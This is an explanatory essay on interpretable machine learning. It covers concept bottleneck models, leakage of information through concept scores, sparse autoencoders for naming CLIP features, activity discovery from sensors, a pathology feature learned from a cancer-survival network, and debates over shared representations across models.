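| F1, averaged over materials | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| F1 for metal | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 for fabric | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 for foam | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| F1 for wood | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| F1 for paper | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| F1 for sandpaper | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| F1 for vinyl | 0.07 | 0.85 |

This gap of almost 30 points is much larger than the one for birds, and both routes had the same sensors. However, the test had only 27 recordings, so on average the adjective route got about 16 right and the direct route about 24. Sandpaper and vinyl had two test recordings each. The adjective route was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points over five training runs, compared with 1.7 for the direct route. All the recordings came from three people, and Hogendoorn didn't reserve any one person's recordings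 for testing, so we don't know whether either route works with a new person's finger.

Hogendoorn suggests two causes for the gap. Four adjectives may leave out details that distinguish the materials, and errors in the predicted ratings carry over into the choice of material. The thesis doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

An earlier experiment on the same collection points towards the second. In *Predicting materials and their perceptual attributes from tactile signals*, a 2025 conference abstract, Zou and Vardar gave standard classifiers people's actual ratings on all eight scales. The best accuracy in identifying the material was 90% with these ratings and 100% with hand-built measurements of the sensor signals. Averaged over all ten classifiers, accuracy was 80% with the ratings and 81% with the measurements. People's adjectives therefore seem to contain most of the information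 needed to identify a material.

The difficulty was predicting the adjectives from the sensor data. Zou and Vardar could predict hot–cold and hard–soft ratings well, with an R² of up to 0.97 and 0.96, but R² never exceeded 0.14 for the four scales that describe texture, including rough–smooth and fine–coarse. People can easily feel coarseness with a fingertip, but these measurements apparently didn't capture it. The test set was also probably very small, since every reported accuracy is a multiple of 10%. Hogendoorn used only four of the scales, while Zou and Vardar used eight, so the missing scales may account for some of the later gap.

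The weak point of the adjective route was easy to find. Hogendoorn blanked out the 15 numbers for one scale at a time and recorded how far the score for the chosen material fell. Hard–soft had the most influence, at 34% of the total, but the first network predicted it worst. Hot–cold had the least influence, at 18%, although the network predicted it best. In the direct route, however, the heat signals mattered more than those from pressing or sliding. Hogendoorn infers that the heat signals contain information about the material that a single hot–cold scale doesn't preserve. Metal, for example, draws heat from the skin quickly at first contact, and the direct network could use how that flow changed over time.

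### How concept scores can leak

A bottleneck can also avoid the cost of its names by using the scores to carry something else. This is called leakage, and the earlier example of people beside a road shows how it works. Suppose the only concept is "cyclist". The true label allows 65% accuracy in predicting who will enter the lane, because it leaves out which way the person is facing. Joint training could produce these scores:

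| Reading | True label | "Cyclist" score | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian facing away | 0 | 0.05 | Stays out |
| Pedestrian facing the road | 0 | 0.20 | Enters |
| Cyclist facing away | 1 | 0.80 | Stays out |
| Cyclist facing the road | 1 | 0.95 | Enters |

Rounded to 0 or 1, the scores detect cyclists perfectly. Yet the final predictions are right 75% of the time, as often as when all four readings are kept separate. A score of 0.20 means a pedestrian facing the road, though it looks like slight doubt about whether the person is a cyclist.

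Correcting the concept scores then makes the predictions worse. If an engineer replaces every score with its true label, and f treats 0 like 0.05 and 1 like 0.95, accuracy falls back to 65%.

Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts g in any way that improves the final prediction. Sequential training doesn't adjust g this way, but f can still learn to use patterns that happen to exist in g's scores. Independent training prevents f from learning these patterns, because f doesn't receive g's scores until training is over.

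Some of the joint bird model's advantage might come from leakage. Koh and colleagues set λ at only 0.01, and they attribute the improvement to the model's freedom to modify the concepts. Its attribute errors were no higher than those of the other versions (3.1% against 3.4%), but the cyclist example shows that a model can have low concept error and still leak a lot. However, leakage on its own would tend to make corrections harmful, so the large gains from correcting concepts suggest that their models relied heavily on the named concepts.

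### Measuring and limiting leakage

One way to define the amount of leakage is

I(Ĉ; Y | C)

which is the information that the scores Ĉ give about the outcome Y once the true concepts C are known. In the example, the scores carry 0.28 bits about the outcome and the true label carries 0.07, so 0.21 bits leak.

With 112 scores, this quantity is hard to estimate directly, but two simpler tests can reveal the problem. Researchers can take cases with identical true concepts and train a separate classifier to predict the outcome from the scores. If the classifier does better than it could without the scores, the scores contain information beyond the concept labels. They can also replace the scores with the true concepts and see whether the final predictions get worse.

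Some of that extra information may be legitimate. A model might score a large bony spur 0.95 and a small one 0.6, even though both are labeled "present". The formula counts this difference as leakage, but a doctor would consider the scores a fair description of the spurs. So someone still has to check what the extra information describes.

Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the code in the cyclist example and the gain in accuracy. It would also remove real uncertainty, which made the sleep-stage probabilities useful for detecting narcolepsy. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem when the list of attributes is long. Naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, and 112 yes-or-no attributes can hold 112 bits, so a jointly trained model could still encode the species by getting a few attributes systematically wrong.

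Independent training has a drawback too. On birds, it scored four points lower than joint training, though some of that gap may have come from joint training's better attribute scores.

If people can identify the extra information hidden in the scores, the best remedy is to add it to the list as a named concept. With "facing the road" as a second concept, the model in the example reaches 75%, its scores match their names, and an engineer can correct either one.

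Leakage doesn't always restore the performance lost to a bottleneck. Hogendoorn's second network was trained on the first one's predictions, as in sequential training, and received 60 finely graded numbers as input, but it still performed far worse than the direct route.

### Adding a channel without names

A designer who can't name what is missing can let it through openly. The final prediction becomes

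ŷ = f(ĉ, s)

where s is a side channel, an embedding computed from the same reading. The information available to f then splits into two parts:

I(Y; C, S) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; S | C)

Here C stands for the named concepts and S for the side channel. In the cyclist example, a side channel that records which way people face adds the same 0.21 bits and ten points of accuracy that leakage supplied, so the "cyclist" score can again represent only cyclists.

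A side channel for learned features adds less when the list of named categories is already good. The gap between a bottleneck model, which uses only the named categories, and an unrestricted network gives a rough estimate of how much it could add. That gap is zero for knee grades, two to seven points for birds, and about 30 points for touch. The driving model MoST uses both kinds of input, adding learned tokens to boxes and a road map.

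The drawback, as Koh and colleagues point out, is that with a side channel nobody can change one concept in isolation. If a radiologist deletes a spur that the model reported by mistake, the embedding may still contain whatever looked like a spur, and the predicted grade may hardly change. In an extreme case, f could make its prediction without using the named concepts at all.

Engineers can check for this by blanking out the named concepts and the side channel in turn, much as Hogendoorn did with the adjectives. If accuracy barely changes without the side channel, the named concepts were enough. But if removing the named concepts makes little difference, they play little part in the decision, and correcting them will achieve little. In a test of this kind, MoST relied much more on its road map than on its boxes. Engineers can also reduce overlap during training by penalising the side channel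 for carrying information that the named concepts already cover.

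## Attempts to name what a model has learned

A side channel lets a model use information that nobody has named, but people may still want to know what that information is. Some researchers therefore reverse the order of a concept bottleneck. They let a model learn freely, then try to name what it has learned.

Interpreting an embedding one number at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to separate them by rewriting each embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary.

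### How a sparse autoencoder works

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions. For an embedding a, the autoencoder calculates

z = max(0, E a), â = D z

where E and D are tables of weights that training adjusts. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and z has many more entries than a. Each feature also has its own column in D, called its dictionary vector. The reconstruction â is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

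Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σ z_c

where z_c is the strength of feature c. The first term is the error in reconstructing the embedding. The second charges a price for every active feature, and λ sets the price. Suppose that raising a feature from 0 to 0.5 would reduce the error by 0.3. With λ = 1 the penalty would rise by 0.5, so the feature stays off. With λ = 0.1 it would rise by only 0.05, so the feature comes on.

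This training needs no labels. It also doesn't reward features for making sense to people, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparse features won't necessarily do so.

### Finding a word for each feature

CLIP gives pictures and text embeddings in the same space, so researchers can compare a dictionary vector directly with words. Rao and colleagues took the 20,000 most common English words and named each feature c by the rule

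name(c) = arg max over v of cos(p_c, t_v)

where p_c is the feature's dictionary vector, t_v is CLIP's embedding of the word v, and cos measures how closely their directions match. The resulting names included "pink", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The pictures that most strongly activated "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species.

Each feature is named after the closest word, whether or not any word fits. To test the names, Rao and colleagues chose features whose match with their word was high, intermediate or low, and showed people the pictures that activated each feature most. People found these features more consistent than CLIP's original numbers, but consistency fell as the match got worse, and some features had no theme that people could recognise. Because the researchers chose features by quality of match, the ratings can't be used to estimate how much of the whole dictionary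 is well named. The ratings also cover only the pictures that activate each feature most, and weaker activations may mean something else.

In a smaller test, Rao and colleagues used photographs of scenes that people had labelled with attributes. They limited the feature names to those attributes and compared what the named features detected with the human labels. The overlap (attributes on both lists as a share of those on either) was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP matched the photographs to the attribute words directly. The names were therefore a weak guide to when a person would use the same word, although the attribute list may have lacked words for some features.

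A feature can get a strange name when the vocabulary lacks the right word. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges.

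### Does the name matter to the prediction?

Rao and colleagues then used the features as a concept bottleneck for four standard image collections. The table gives accuracy with one of the larger versions of CLIP.

| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's full embedding | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Features discovered, then named | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
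| Best earlier bottleneck | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.7% | 81.2% |

The discovered features scored at most one point below the full embedding. They also did slightly better than earlier bottlenecks, which mostly used concepts that a language model suggested for the task. But with a smaller version of CLIP, one earlier method did better on two of the four collections.

These scores are not evidence that the names are right. The classifier uses only the features' strengths, so shuffling all the names would not change its accuracy.

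An experiment with birds tests the names better. In the training pictures, every landbird had land behind it and every waterbird had water, so a classifier could rely on the background to tell them apart. The test pictures also showed landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% when the researchers kept only the features whose names had to do with birds, and fell to 60.8% when they removed those features. Random names would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. But even with only bird features, the classifier recognised 91% of waterbirds on water and just 71% of those on land, so some "bird" features may still have responded to the background.

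### Borrowing names from video

CLIP's features are relatively easy to name because CLIP learned from captions, which radar readings don't have. *OrganicHAR* (Patidar, Arakawa and colleagues, 2025) took the names from video instead. The system learns in five steps to recognise household activities.

1. Radar, lidar and a heat sensor with only 10 by 10 pixels record a kitchen. A household can add a motion sensor on the wrist, along with depth and body-pose sensors.
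2. A clustering program finds five-second patterns that recur, and a second program flags moments that earlier readings make improbable.
3. For these moments only, a vision-language model watches the matching video and describes where the person is, what they are doing and which objects they are using.
4. A language model merges descriptions that mean the same thing into one label.
5. Classifiers learn to predict the labels from the sensors, after which the household no longer needs the camera.

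Only 9% to 11% of the video went to the vision-language model.

Users can choose the granularity. The system gives each pair of labels i and j a similarity S_ij, based on their actions, objects, locations and purposes. It then merges labels into groups in which every pair satisfies

S_ij ≥ 1 − λ

so a higher λ gives fewer and broader categories. (This λ has nothing to do with the autoencoder's.)

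Patidar and colleagues tested the system on 12 people making breakfast in three kitchens. It found 15 labels in total, four to eight per person. The total combines all three levels of granularity, so some labels contain others. The labels included counter activity, food preparation, preparing cereal or a sandwich, beverage preparation, coffee preparation, having tea or coffee, and eating or drinking. Others were using the sink, washing dishes or hands, cleaning the counter, opening cabinets or drawers, getting food from storage, and organising the kitchen.

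| Granularity | Accuracy of the labels, all sensors | Recogniser's accuracy, basic sensors | Recogniser's accuracy, all sensors | Recogniser's F1, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (λ = 0.4) | 91.7% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 0.87 |
| Medium (λ = 0.3) | 87.1% | 75.2% | 78.8% | 0.71 |
| Fine (λ = 0.2) | 85.9% | 70.4% | 73.2% | 0.56 |

The first column of figures compares the labels with a human observer's, after the researchers translated the observer's terms into the system's. The other columns show how well the sensors alone predicted an activity. F1 fell much faster than accuracy as the categories became finer, which suggests that the recogniser did badly on the less common activities.

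The sensors only partly determine the categories in Patidar and colleagues' method, although they present it as letting the sensors do so. The sensors determine which moments get a description, but the similarity between labels depends on what the words mean, not on whether the sensors can tell two activities apart. With the basic sensors at medium granularity, the recogniser often confused food preparation with organising the kitchen and using the sink. Patidar and colleagues also report no test of a fixed list of activities on the same recordings, so their results can't show that discovered labels are better.

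The advantage of discovery is clearer in people's homes. Over a week in each of five homes, the system found stovetop cooking and three other activities in every home, but rice-cooker use in only one and waste disposal in only one other. A list written in advance could easily have left out the last two. Accuracy at medium granularity averaged 74.2% and ranged from 60% to 95%.

The names also depended on the model that supplied them. GPT-4.1 produced a usable description for 92% of the selected moments and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

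### A tissue feature that pathologists learned from a model

In medicine, researchers can also test whether a named category predicts what happens to patients. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from microscope slides which patients with stage II or III cancer would die of the disease. Doctors often find it hard to decide how much chemotherapy to give these patients.

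Nine known characteristics, including age, tumour grade and how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To find out what else affected the scores, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and used embeddings from a separate network to sort them into 200 clusters of similar-looking tissue. Together, the amounts of these clusters in each patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one test set and 80% in the other.

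Three pathologists then described the ten most informative clusters. In cluster 72, small groups of abnormal tumour cells lay next to fat. The network gave patches in this cluster an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. The researchers called this pattern the tumour adipose feature.

They compared how well the full score and the amount of this one feature predicted death from the cancer within five years.

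| Patients | AUC of the network's score | AUC of the named feature |
|---|---|---|
| First test set (1,239) | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Second test set (738) | 0.686 | 0.682 |

An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so the feature kept about 81% of the score's advantage over chance in the first set and 98% in the second. Among stage III patients in the second set, it did slightly better than the score. A program measured the feature for this comparison, so the figures show how much of the advantage the category preserved, not how much people could preserve by looking for the feature.

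People could learn to recognise the feature in single patches. Two pathologists and three people from other backgrounds each judged 200 patches, with accuracies from 87.0% to 95.5%.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the feature under more realistic conditions. Two pathologists studied example patches, then used ordinary microscopes to examine all the tumour slides of 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

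The two chose the same one of these four grades 72% of the time. They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread, for a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pathologists already use cancer in small vessels as a sign, but L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for spotting it on standard slides.

Patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer itself the ratio was 2.29, but with only 36 such deaths the interval was wide, from 1.09 to 4.70. Patients with the feature in one or several places had no clear increase in risk. The useful category therefore seems to be "widespread" rather than "present", and the pathologists had to make that distinction themselves. L'Imperio and colleagues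 didn't run the network on these patients, so we don't know how much of the network's predictive value the human scoring kept.

### Was the feature named correctly?

Another group of pathologists had independently described a similar sign, which they called SARIFA. It requires tumour cells to touch fat directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. The 25 patches most typical of cluster 72 all met SARIFA's stricter definition, but only 66.9% of all 175 patches from the cluster did. None of the 125 patches outside the cluster met it.

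Of the remaining patches in the cluster, many had a thin layer of other tissue between tumour and fat, in some only mucus touched the fat, and in others the supposed tumour cells were nerve or immune cells.

Reitsam and colleagues then looked at 138 cancers without direct contact between tumor and fat. The machine-found feature was present in about a third of them, and those patients did not have significantly worse outcomes. This suggests that "next to fat" was too broad a name and that "touching fat" is closer to what matters. The group was small, though, and the researchers had developed the rival definition themselves.

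Later work supports the general finding. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients in four international groups, reports that patients given high risk scores by a network more often had direct contact between tumour and fat, as well as established warning signs such as poor differentiation. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* cautions that all its studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers looked back at patients whose treatment was over.

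### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, researchers reported a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Networks have since predicted sex from other collections of eye photographs, though not always as well. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed group of clinic patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021).

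Explanations have made less progress. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to predict sex from measurements that eye doctors already understood, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Predictions from these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. On average, women's discs were more oval, their retinas reflected more green and blue light, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision.

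People can now name some differences between the sexes. But the measurements and the 2018 network were based on different groups of people, so we can't find how much is still unexplained by subtracting 0.78 from 0.97. The measurements also don't show that any network relies on these differences. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the features behind the prediction are still hard to identify, even with heat maps.

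The colon researchers got further because they tested their candidate names against the network's own scores. Someone could do the same for the retina by calculating how much of the variation in a network's scores the named measurements explain. If they explained most of it, we would largely know what the network had learned. There is also less reason to fund the retinal work, because doctors usually know a patient's sex and predicting it has little practical use.

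### Coining new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for machine concepts instead of trying to fit them to familiar ones. A familiar word encourages people to assume that a model's concept matches their own. One example is a "sentiment neuron", a single number in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

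They also cite evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. In an earlier project, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Their own method works on language models. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and collect pairs of answers, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding, E_w, to minimise

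average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where x is a prompt containing the word, y_c is the preferred answer, y_r is the rejected one, and the loss L is low when the model favours y_c. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with three new words on Google's language model Gemma. One made Gemma follow length instructions that it otherwise did not follow. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally answered 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma needed far fewer guesses to find the right number.

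Both of those words taught a human concept to a machine, whereas the third gave people a word for what Gemma rated as a good answer. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively, and its own ratings of such answers averaged 3.8 out of 5. When asked for the opposite, it often refused to answer, and the average was 3.2. These results hint at what Gemma rates highly, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people could learn the concept well enough to predict its ratings. Doctors have come closer to this with the tumour adipose feature, a new term for a machine's category that other people learned and applied to new patients.

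One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new concept in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are impractical for anything people need to mention often, just as it would be impractical to describe a house every time if English had no word for it. The colon case partly supports both views. Pathologists defined the feature entirely in existing words, and the dispute over "next to" and "touching" shows how much the definition mattered. The short name made the feature easier to discuss but didn't clarify its boundaries.

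### Do capable models learn the same categories?

Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. If this is right, people might be able to name a category once and use the name for many models.

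Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers give two models the same n items and list the k items that each model places closest to item i. The average overlap is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists. A value of 1 means that the models agree on every neighbour. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including those far apart.

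Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why such scores can rise without real convergence. Embeddings with more numbers can have higher similarity by chance. Larger models also have more layers, which gives researchers who report the best match between any two layers more chances to find a high score. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that the pairs no longer corresponded and measured how much similarity was left. After the correction, the evidence for global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. They describe this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

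The dispute remains open because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a global trend. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. If researchers may stretch and rotate one model's embeddings freely to fit another's, almost any two models will match on a limited number of items, but if they require identical distances, models of different sizes generally can't match.

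*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a more philosophical objection, that the apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. For example, two networks trained on knee X-rays from the same clinics could agree closely because both learned the same shortcut.

Agreement about neighbours would still help with naming. If two models both place a group of X-rays close together, a name people have worked out for the group in one model may be a good first guess for the other. But people may have no word for a group that appears in both models. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines exceed human ability, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such machines can.

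### What people can't do with an unnamed category

An accurate score can be useful before anyone has named what it measures, but without a definition people can't, for example, say in advance what the category covers. The definition "tumour cells touching fat" excludes mucus and nerve cells on slides no one has seen yet. With an unnamed cluster, people have to collect examples of what the software puts there to find out what it covers.

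A definition also lets people dispute a single decision. Most disagreements between the two readers in the study by Reitsam and colleagues were over whether a thin rim of tissue separated the tumour from the fat, which they could settle by going back to the slide. With only a cluster number, a pathologist could check the software's arithmetic but would have no grounds for saying that a patch didn't belong in the cluster. The name also has to describe what the score measures, and leakage can prevent that.

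The third difficulty is that a category's meaning can shift. Shani lists revision among the things people do with concepts, as when someone learns that the okapi, despite its stripes, isn't a kind of zebra. Suppose a hospital buys a new slide scanner and twice as many patches fall into cluster 72. Software can easily detect the increase, but without a definition nobody can tell whether more patients have the feature or the cluster has started to include something else. A pathologist who knows the definition can check the new patches for fat. Otherwise the hospital would have to wait and see whether the score still predicted deaths, which in the colon study required five years of follow-up.
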